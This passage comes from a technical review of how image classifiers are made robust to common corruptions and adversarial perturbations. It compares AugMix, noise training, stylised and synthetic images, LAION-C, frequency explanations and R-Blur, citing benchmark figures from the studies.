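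x_augmix = m × x + (1 − m) × [w₁ × chain₁(x) + w₂ × chain₂(x) + w₃ × chain₃(x)]

Suppose a colour value is 100, the three chains turn it into 140, 60 and 100, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 108. With m = 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 108 = 104.8. A long chain of operations can distort an image until it no longer looks like its category. Blending keeps the image closer to the original, so training can use a wide variety of operations.

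The second half of the method is a consistency loss. For every photograph, the network classifies the original and two AugMix versions, and training penalises disagreement between the three sets of probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂:

L(p₀, y) + λ × JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If M is the average of the three sets of probabilities, JS is the mean of their Kullback-Leibler divergences from M. The weight λ is 12, according to *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which tests the same loss on several architectures.

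With that weight, the penalty for disagreement can be much larger than the ordinary loss. Suppose a network gives "panda" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and on one altered version, but 0.3 on a second altered version, with all other categories counted as one. The divergence is about 0.19, so the penalty is 2.3, while the ordinary loss on the original image is only 0.1. If the probability on the second altered version were 0.8, the penalty would fall to 0.11.

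Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributed on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10. A WideResNet-40-2 had an error rate of 26.9% with standard training, 17.0% with single random chains, and 14.7% with single random chains and the consistency loss. Mixing several chains without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the full method, which includes the loss, gave 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the variety of the random augmentations.

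On ImageNet, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The 80.6% baseline is 3.9 points worse than the one Hendrycks and Dietterich published for the same architecture with the same clean error. When Rusak and colleagues tested the released AugMix network, they got 65%, against 77% for a standard ResNet-50. Both comparisons show a gain of about 12 points, but comparing a score from one paper with a baseline from the other would be misleading. Rusak and colleagues also question how separate the training and test images are, since posterised images look similar to heavily compressed JPEGs.

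### Stylised images

A third recipe uses style transfer, in which a neural network repaints a photograph with the colours and textures of another picture, often a painting. The objects keep their outlines, but their surfaces no longer help to identify them, which is meant to make the classifier depend less on texture. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that training on a mixture of ordinary and stylised ImageNet photographs lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%. Adding stylised images to AugMix lowered its mCE from 68.4% to 64.9%, but raised its clean error from 22.4% to 25.2%.

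Rusak and colleagues tested all of these recipes on ResNet-50 under the same conditions, which makes theirs the most useful comparison of this first generation of methods:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Accuracy without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
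| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise with local patterns, plus stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

The ranking depends on whether the noise corruptions are included. Both noise recipes beat AugMix on the full test, but AugMix beats them by about 3 points on the twelve non-noise corruptions, which none of the three used in training. The combination in the last row, whose generator can produce patterns a few pixels wide, is best on both measures but has the lowest accuracy on clean images.

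### Stylised synthetic images

More recently, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on real photographs and a million images from a diffusion model. Roughly half of the images in each batch were synthetic. They used style transfer to apply the styles of 1,000 paintings to a random share of both kinds of image, and added TrivialAugment, which transforms images with randomly chosen operations.

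Their style transfer works on the internal features of a pretrained network. For each feature channel, it subtracts the photograph's mean μ(c) and divides by its standard deviation σ(c), then substitutes the values from the painting s:

AdaIN(c, s) = σ(s) × (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

A decoder network turns the altered features back into a picture. Siedel and colleagues suggest that this repainting helps because diffusion models generate convincing shapes but less convincing textures, and repainting replaces the textures. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of features in two sets of images, with lower values meaning greater similarity. Repainting every synthetic CIFAR-10 image raised the FID from 2.5 to 52, a much worse score. Yet on CIFAR-100, accuracy on both clean and corrupted images was highest when 40% to 50%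 of the synthetic images were repainted, so a lower FID did not mean better training data.

A WideResNet-28-4 trained with the new method for 600 passes through the data reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. The previous best method, NoisyMix, reached 92.8% and 72.78% with equally long training. On the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 categories, the lead was larger, at 50.15% against 41.31%, though the abstract gives 50.86% for the new method. These versions of the method also included random erasing and added noise on the two CIFAR sets.

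Shorter training runs show how much each ingredient contributed:

| Training | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | Tiny ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.84% | 24.61% |
| Synthetic images | 51.96% | 33.74% |
| Style transfer | 62.27% | 34.82% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.87% | 39.40% |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 70.10% | 44.41% |
| All three | 71.56% | 48.00% |

TrivialAugment, the simplest of the three, gives the largest gain on its own. On CIFAR-100-C, combining it with random erasing and noise gives 71.16% accuracy on the fifteen main corruptions, almost the same as the 71.14% from combining it with style transfer and synthetic images. The evidence for adding style transfer and synthetic images therefore comes mainly from Tiny ImageNet, where that combination reaches 49.26%, compared with 40.33% for TrivialAugment with random erasing and noise. Each pass through the data with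 the style transfer combination takes 2.6 to 2.7 times as long as in standard training.

Synthetic images alone help much less here than they did in adversarial training. Wu and colleagues gained about 17 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by making 90% of the training images synthetic. Siedel and colleagues found that synthetic images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C only from 71.55% to 72.76%. The networks and the number of synthetic images differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

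Pretraining can matter more than any of these ingredients. Siedel and colleagues also briefly trained an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet. Without special augmentation, it scored 54.63% on the corrupted test, better than the best WideResNet, and their method raised this to 61.99%. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of the pretraining data, which probably helped.

### A flat-minima explanation

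None of these results explains why training on one set of alterations should help with a different set. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) offers an explanation based on the shape of the loss around a trained network's weights. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and sharp if the loss rises quickly.

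Their first theorem links changes to the input with changes to the weights. For example, if a model has one input x = 2 and one weight θ = 3, and its output is θ × x, raising x by 0.1 changes the output from 6 to 6.3, and so does raising θ by 0.15. Yoo and Yoon show that, under certain conditions, the same holds for a network: for every small change to an image, some change to the weights has the same effect, and vice versa. Training that keeps the loss low for all images near the original should therefore also keep it low for nearby weights. Their second theorem states that the sharpest perfect solution for the altered images is at least as flat as the sharpest one for the originals. The third gives an upper limit, based on flatness, on the error on new kinds of images.

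The argument assumes that the alterations have some chance of producing every sufficiently small change to an image. To check this, Yoo and Yoon measured the distances between original and altered CIFAR-100 images. AugMix produced many images close to the originals. RandAugment, which applies random transformations, and PixMix, which blends in other pictures, produced a few. StyleAug and DeepAugment, which use image-generating networks, produced almost none, although DeepAugment produced many on ImageNet. Yoo and Yoon report that methods that cover small changes well improve robustness more consistently across corruptions, attacks and changes of visual style.

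This test does not fully support the assumption, because it measures how far the altered images are from the original but not whether they lie in every direction around it. A few random rotations and colour changes cannot cover every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, although Gaussian noise can, at least before pixel values are clipped. Training on stylised images also improves accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6 points even though style transfer changes images a lot, so covering the area close to each original image can't be the whole explanation.

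The theorem's upper limit on error includes a term for the difference between the training images and the test images, and training on altered images does not reduce this term. If the two sets are completely distinguishable, as clean and very noisy photographs nearly are, the term alone reaches 100%, so the theorem does not rule out any error rate. The theorem gives a reason to prefer flat minima, but it does not predict how much accuracy a training method will gain on ImageNet-C.

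### Robustness in the early layers

Two 2026 papers from the same group examine robustness inside the network. In the first, *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the outputs of different layers and compared their accuracy on clean and corrupted images. AugMix narrowed the accuracy gap considerably in the later layers of a ResNet-50, but hardly at all in layers 1 and 10.

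They then followed a ResNet-18 through standard training. In its early layers, the features of clean and corrupted versions of the same image were most alike near the beginning of training and became less alike as it continued. This alone doesn't show that the early layers had learned anything useful, because a layer that ignored its input would produce identical features for every image. Stronger evidence comes from two interventions in training. In one, Yang and colleagues froze the early layers after an initial period and continued to train the rest. In the other, they later reset the early layers to weights saved earlier in training, then trained those layers at a much lower learning rate.

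With ResNet-50, freezing raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting raised it to 43.1%. Neither method used extra or altered images, so the gains support the claim that standard training loses some useful robustness, but they are smaller than the gains from AugMix or Gaussian noise. Resetting combined with an improved training recipe reached 46.5%, but the 7.3-point gain over the original baseline includes the effect of the recipe.

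*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines which individual features stay stable when images are corrupted. It scores each feature by how much its value changes relative to the change in the image. In a standard ResNet-18, the share of stable features fell from layer to layer. The researchers divided the first layer's features into a more stable half and a less stable half, switched off one half at a time, and retrained a linear classifier on the network's output. Networks that kept the more stable half lost less accuracy on corrupted images.

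Their training method uses this result between passes through the data. It compares a layer's features on clean and corrupted images and keeps the filters, usually half of them, whose features change least. It replaces the rest with altered copies of those filters, made by shuffling channels and then flipping or transposing the weights. The method does not make the finished network larger or slower.

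| Starting point | Clean accuracy, before and after | ImageNet-C mCE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7%, 74.5% | 76.7%, 72.4% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 76.2%, 74.9% | 72.8%, 68.1% |
| ResNet-50 with a modern recipe | 80.7%, 79.5% | 66.5%, 61.5% |
| ConvNeXt-base with a modern recipe | 84.0%, 82.9% | 53.6%, 50.7% |

The refinement lowers mCE by 3 to 5 points each time, and lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 points. Its gain adds to the gain from AugMix, which fits the finding that AugMix barely changes the early layers. However, Yang and colleagues started from a weak AugMix network. Even after refinement, its mCE was 68.1%, worse than the 65% that Rusak and colleagues measured for the released AugMix network. In the table, a modern training recipe with stronger augmentation and better optimisation lowers ResNet-50's mCE by 10 points, about twice as much as the refinement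 does.

### Web-scale training data and LAION-C

ImageNet-C was meant to test networks on kinds of damage absent from their training images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that it no longer does so for models trained on huge collections of web images. They searched LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. A model trained on LAION may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar damage. This objection applies less to the ResNet-50 experiments above, which used only ImageNet photographs and known alterations.

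Their replacement, LAION-C, has six artificial distortions that are unlikely to be common on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another small picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.
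- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares lighter and darker.

The test applies each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, which produces 131,040 distorted images. The photographs fall into 16 broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat", so random guessing would be about 6% accurate.

Li and colleagues also measured the FID between LAION and each test set. It was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, so LAION-C's images are less like the training data. They also report that LAION-C is harder for models than a 16-category version of ImageNet-C. This is weaker evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar, because a distortion can be hard for other reasons, for example if it hides most of the object.

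To compare models with people, the researchers showed 19 students distorted images, each for 2.5 seconds, and collected 11,400 answers. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best human" row below combines results from several people.

| Model or observer | LAION-C overall | Glitched | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9% | 20.8% | 7.0% |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 57.3% | 69.8% | 24.6% |
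| EVA giant, pretrained on 30 million images | 67.5% | 70.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 65.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 46.2% | 38.1% |
| Best human | 55.2% | 78.7% | 35.7% |
| Average human | 47.0% | 71.0% | 29.1% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models from 2024, tested on a sample of the images. The large vision models do far better than ResNet-50 even on these unusual distortions, so exposure to common corruptions can't fully explain their advantage. It is impossible to tell what does, because model size, architecture and training data all differ between the rows. The main results also don't include any network trained with AugMix, stylised images or Gaussian noise, so they don't show whether those training methods help with unfamiliar distortions.

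Li and colleagues trained the ViT-H model on photographs from the ImageNet training set altered with the six LAION-C distortions. Its average accuracy on distorted images rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted images in the same 16 categories fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. They ran this test to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them. The result also means that a high score on a corruption benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was trained on the same distortions.

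At the strongest sticker setting, the patches cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think the best models probably score highly by using the parts of the background that remain visible. If so, a model can be more robust than people on this test while paying less attention to the object.

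## Experiments on whether robustness carries over

A deployed network will receive images damaged in ways its designers did not foresee, so it matters whether training on one kind of altered image also helps with others. Researchers have tested whether robustness carries over from one corruption to another, from random noise to attacks, and from attacks to common corruptions. Their results conflict, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how strong the training perturbations were and how closely they resembled those in the test images.

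### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained nine copies of ResNet-50 to sort photographs into 16 broad categories. One copy was trained on ordinary colour photographs, and each of the others on photographs with a single alteration, such as low contrast, blur, rotation or noise. The researchers also tested people, showing them each picture for a fifth of a second. Every network trained on an alteration beat the people by a large margin on that alteration. On other alterations, this training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt in others.

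The most striking failure was between salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Networks trained on eight kinds of image at once did well on all eight, but reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the one kind of noise left out. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. Gao and colleagues report a similar lack of transfer between blur and noise in vision transformers. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reuses the 2018 networks and the human trials to compare human and machine vision.

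These results seem to contradict the previous section's finding that training with Gaussian noise improves accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that the noise in the 2018 experiments was far stronger than theirs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence that the strength of the noise matters. On CIFAR-10-C, a standard network had 76.3% accuracy. Training with noise of standard deviation up to 0.1 raised this to 81.2%, but noise of up to 0.4 lowered it to 74.7%.

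The share of clean images matters too. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images that all had noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its loss was lowest at almost exactly that noise level and rose when the noise was either weaker or stronger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the length of the noise vector is almost always close to 0.05 × √3072, or 2.77, and training hardly ever includes a smaller disturbance. Leaving half of each batch clean and doubling the noise in the other half raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. On corrupted images from 100 ImageNet categories, noise on every training image lowered accuracy from 47.5% to 46.7%, while noise on half of them raised it to 55.2%. Training at a single noise level can't fully explain the 2018 failures,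 because Geirhos and colleagues varied the strength of the distortion from image to image.

Another experiment that left one corruption out had a much better outcome. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks on all but one of a set of corruptions and tested them on the missing one. Compared with standard training, accuracy was higher for 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test this way and slightly lower for brightness. It rose from 54% to 90% for impulse noise and from 57% to 85% for frosted-glass blur. However, the network tested on impulse noise had been trained on shot noise and speckle noise, which are closely related to it.

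### Similarity between training and test images

It is hard to judge by eye whether two alterations are similar, as shown by the failure of robustness to carry over between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) measured similarity using a network instead. In a small initial experiment, training with shifts, rotations and other geometric changes improved accuracy on motion-blurred images, even though no training images had been blurred, while training with colour changes did not. The geometric training overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and a picture overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks blurred. Removing the test corruptions from the list of training operations is therefore not enough to keep training and test images separate.

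Their measure, the minimal sample distance, takes four steps:

1. Apply an alteration to 100 images and record the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a standard network.
2. Average this result over 100 random versions of the test corruption.
3. Do step 1 for 100,000 random samples from the training recipe.
4. Take the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest of these samples.

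In symbols, with f(a) as the average change caused by a training alteration a, and c as the corruption:

d = min over sampled a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

The measure uses the nearest sample because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise. A training recipe can therefore cover many corruptions by using a small fraction of its images for each.

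They tested the measure on CIFAR-10-C using all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so combinations closer to a corruption usually led to lower error on it. For brightness, distance and error had little relationship.

If similarity explains the gains on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from the originals to make a new test, ImageNet-C-bar. They set the strength of these corruptions so that a standard ResNet-50 had about the same error on both tests. The last column of the table gives the reduction in error on ImageNet-C-bar divided by the reduction on ImageNet-C.

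| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Gaussian noise in patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Learned noise with local patterns | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

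AutoAugment applies a mixture of transformations that its designers tuned for clean accuracy. The shares for the last two rows and for learned noise are approximate, because those networks came from other groups and had different training settings. Even so, it is fairly clear that recipes with many different operations keep more than half of their gain and that noise in patches keeps almost none. Five other networks, which did not rely mainly on augmentation, had about the same error on both tests or did better on the new one, so the new test is not simply harder.

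A benchmark score depends heavily on which corruptions its designers included. DeepAugment with AugMix cut error on single-frequency noise by 31 points, but on "inverse sparkles" by only about 2. The distance measure can also miss similarities between corruptions. It rated a noise with scattered dark pixels as far from everything in ImageNet-C, yet all the recipes reduced error on it, probably because it resembles impulse noise. If the dark-pixel noise and a checkerboard pattern are excluded, training with noise in patches gives an error of 57.2%, against 57.4% for standard training.

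### From errors in noise to the nearest adversarial example

In the control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on random noise gave almost no protection against attacks. Ford and colleagues nevertheless argue that errors on noisy images and adversarial examples have the same cause, and give a formula that connects the two.

Imagine the set of all possible images as a space in which each colour value is one dimension. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near a given image, like a wall, at an l2 distance d. Gaussian noise pushes the image in a random direction, but only the part of the push directed straight at the wall can carry it across. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. The classifier makes an error when this number exceeds d, which happens with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative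 normal distribution. Calling this error rate μ and solving for d gives:

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

If noise with σ = 0.1 gives an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.326, or about 0.23, away, because the inverse normal function of 0.01 is −2.326. For a CIFAR-10 image, the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, which is more than 20 times that distance. This is the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues in geometric form, since nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary of the error region.

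The formula also shows why noise training is an inefficient defence. With the same σ, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.31. The error rate in noise would have to fall below about 3 in 10 million to push that distance beyond 0.5, the usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10. Real networks have far higher error rates. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

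To test whether real boundaries behave like flat ones, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors for each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For both standard and noise-trained networks, most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images fell close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed from that line most, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. Noise training mainly raised the noise level needed to cause 1% errors, while adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error.

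The formula assumes a flat boundary and can be far off when the boundary is curved. Suppose a classifier is right about every image within a distance of 5.7 of a CIFAR-10 photograph and wrong about every image beyond that. Noise with σ = 0.1 crosses that limit about 1% of the time, so the formula would put the nearest error at a distance of 0.23, when it is actually 5.7 away. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for boundaries of any shape, but it limits the distance to an error from the noisy images, not from the clean one. If 1% of the noisy images cause errors, at least half of all the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error.

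The assumption also fails for a real network, the adversarially trained digit classifier of Madry and colleagues. Earlier work suggested that this network roughly rounds each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes to the digits. It resists small l-infinity changes, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 is 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. When random pixels turn black, its accuracy is 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the standard network. This shows that robustness to attacks can rise while robustness to noise falls, though Ford and colleagues treat it as a special case.

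On photographs, noise training gives some protection against weak attacks. Rusak and colleagues attacked their ImageNet networks with an l-infinity budget of 0.001, about one-sixteenth of the usual 4/255. A standard ResNet-50 had 18.1% accuracy, one trained with Gaussian noise had 28.1%, and an adversarially trained network had 58.5%.

Ford and colleagues suggest using the connection to detect gradient masking. They tested several published defences that had relied on masking, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test needs no gradients and takes little computation, so it can give an early warning.

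### Adversarial training and common corruptions

Rusak and colleagues tested published adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C and found them much less accurate than standard networks. Accuracy was 29.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 39.2% for a standard one. For ResNet-152, the figures were 35.0% and 45.0%. Part of the loss comes from lower accuracy on clean images, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was about 15 points behind the standard one.

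The evidence on CIFAR-10-C was mixed. Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues had 80.9% accuracy, against 76.3% for a standard network. Yin and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised average accuracy, from 77% to 81%, but it worsened the mean corruption error from 100 to 108. They calculated this measure using the standard network as the baseline instead of AlexNet. Adversarial training nearly tripled the error on fog, from 10% to 27%. Because the measure is based on ratios to the baseline's error, that increase affects it more than halving a high error rate on noise does.

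According to Kireev and colleagues, earlier studies took ready-made robust networks and did not adjust the perturbation budget. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets. With the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly below the 74.5% of standard training. With a budget of 1/255 it was 82.7%. The results for l2 budgets follow the same course:

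| l2 budget in training | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Frost | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 47.1% | 51.5% | 80.6% | 88.5% | 76.4% | 74.6% |
| 0.05 | 76.0% | 66.4% | 87.5% | 80.8% | 65.9% | 81.9% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 75.1% | 86.9% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 75.0% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 73.7% |

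Kireev and colleagues explain the peak by the trade-off with clean accuracy. A small budget lowers clean accuracy only slightly, from 95.1% to 93.6% at 0.1. As the budget grows, the loss of general accuracy outweighs the added stability, so the network that best resists attacks is not the one that best resists corruptions.

Much of the apparent difference between norms on CIFAR-10 is a difference in the total size of the perturbation. Changing all 3,072 values by 1/255 gives an l2 length of about 0.22, and accuracy with that l-infinity budget is 82.7%, almost the same as the 82.9% for an l2 budget of 0.2. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an l2 length of 1.74, well past the peak in accuracy. The best l2 network still beats the best l-infinity network by 0.7 points.

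Protection against changes of length 0.1 also helps with corruptions that are often 30 or more times larger. Ford's formula suggests a reason, at least for noise. If the distance to the nearest error doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the noise level that causes 1% errors also doubles, so the typical length of that noise rises by a much larger amount, from about 2.4 to 4.8. The argument doesn't extend to fog or contrast, which change an image in a systematic way. Accuracy on both fell even at the smallest budget tested, 0.01.

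The choice of budget does not fully explain the disagreement with Rusak and colleagues, because the benefit nearly disappears on larger images. On the 100 ImageNet categories, the best l2 budget raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%, and the best l-infinity budget only to 47.7%. AugMix with its consistency loss reached 59.3%. A well-chosen budget can evidently avoid the large losses that Rusak and colleagues saw, but adversarial training alone is a weak defence against corruption at this image size. Network size is less likely to explain the small gain, since WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network, improved from 75.6% to 85.5% on CIFAR-10.

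Adversarial training is more useful when added to other methods. Kireev and colleagues developed a version that perturbs the outputs of several layers as well as the pixels, to approximate a measure of how different two pictures look. Adding it to AugMix with the consistency loss raised accuracy from 59.3% to 61.1% on the ImageNet categories and from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C.

### Frequency and the losses on fog and contrast

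Training on noise and training on attacks both reduce accuracy on fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues offer an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies are broad changes in light and colour and high frequencies are fine detail such as edges and texture. Most of the content of natural photographs is at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly across all frequencies, so noise has proportionally more fine detail than a photograph. Many kinds of blur remove or alter fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

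They hypothesize that training on noise or attacks makes a network ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns. This would help when a corruption damages the detail and hurt when it damages the broad patterns. To check, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The networks trained on noise or attacks were much more stable at high frequencies and slightly less stable at the lowest.

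In a further experiment, Yin and colleagues imposed the bias directly by putting a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, in front of a network and training it without noise or attacks.

| CIFAR-10 test images | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
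| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |

The filter alone reproduces the pattern of gains and losses, which is good evidence that discarding fine detail can cause that pattern. But the filter helps much less with shot noise than noise training does, so noise training must do something more than remove high frequencies.

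Training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies is also not enough to make a network robust to that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more stable against low-frequency waves but worse on real fog, with accuracy at the highest severity falling from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but still needs the low frequencies, which contain most of the image. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that such noise destroys the natural statistics of images.

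AutoAugment avoids the trade-off. It is more accurate than standard training on fog and contrast as well as on noise and blur, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations beforehand. The variety of its operations probably explains the result, which agrees with the finding that broad recipes transfer better on ImageNet-C-bar.

How much noise training lowers accuracy on fog depends partly on whether the test images are JPEG-compressed. When Ford and colleagues applied the most severe fog directly to images, noise training lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6%. On the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEG-compressed, the drop was only from 42.9% to 40.3%. Rusak and colleagues used the compressed files and Yin and colleagues did not, so their ImageNet figures are not directly comparable.

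Even if the frequency account is right, filtering out fine detail may not stop attacks, because an attacker can use broader patterns instead. Attacks on a standard network contain more high-frequency change than natural photographs do, but attacks on an adversarially trained network are mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues suggest that this shift might also explain why the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people.

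### Simulated peripheral vision

Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, tried a form of corruption training modelled on the eye. People see sharp detail and full colour only near the point they are looking at. The method, R-Blur, adds Gaussian noise to an image and makes a colour copy and a grey copy. It blurs each copy by an amount that depends on distance from a chosen fixation point, then blends them so that the image is greyer and less sharp away from that point.

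R-Blur uses a random fixation point during training. At test time, a model of human eye movements picks five fixation points for each image. R-Blur raised accuracy on perturbed images by 12 to 25 points over an unmodified network, helping against both attacks and common corruptions. Adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of about 2/255 still did better against attacks, but R-Blur did better on strong corruptions and averaged up to 7 points higher across corruptions.

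R-Blur is a rare example of a process that does not use the network's gradients but still gives substantial protection against attacks. The result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, R-Blur and the corruption tests both include noise and blur, so some of the gain on corruptions may come from this overlap. Second, R-Blur also processes the test images, so the network never receives an attacked picture in full detail. The low-pass filter experiment shows that such processing can change robustness by itself, and the comparison with an unmodified network does not separate this effect from the effect of training.

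## Theory of why input gradients change

Theory is most developed for the input gradient, one of the measurements that researchers call attention. Adversarial training uses this gradient to find its perturbations, so training unsurprisingly changes the gradient too. Researchers have proposed different explanations for why saliency maps become sparser and why they come to look more like the object in the photograph.

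*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) includes early pictures of input gradients that resemble the object. They show the gradient of the loss at each pixel for networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories. After standard training, the gradients looked like noise. After adversarial training, they followed edges and other features that a person would notice, although the researchers had only clipped and rescaled the values. The researchers also attacked the networks with perturbation budgets far larger than those used in training. The attacked images looked like members of another category if the network was adversarially trained, and like noisy copies of the original if it was not. Tsipras and colleagues call these experiments exploratory.

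### How far an attacker can lower a linear score

A linear classifier gives an image x the score w · x + b, the weighted sum of its pixel values plus a constant. The gradient of the score with respect to x is w for every image, so the weights are also the saliency map. If a positive score is correct, an attacker who adds a change δ shifts the score by w · δ and tries to make this shift as negative as possible within the budget ε.

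With an l-infinity budget, the best attack is the fast gradient sign method, which here moves every pixel by the full ε against the sign of its weight. The total drop in the score is:

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + ... + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

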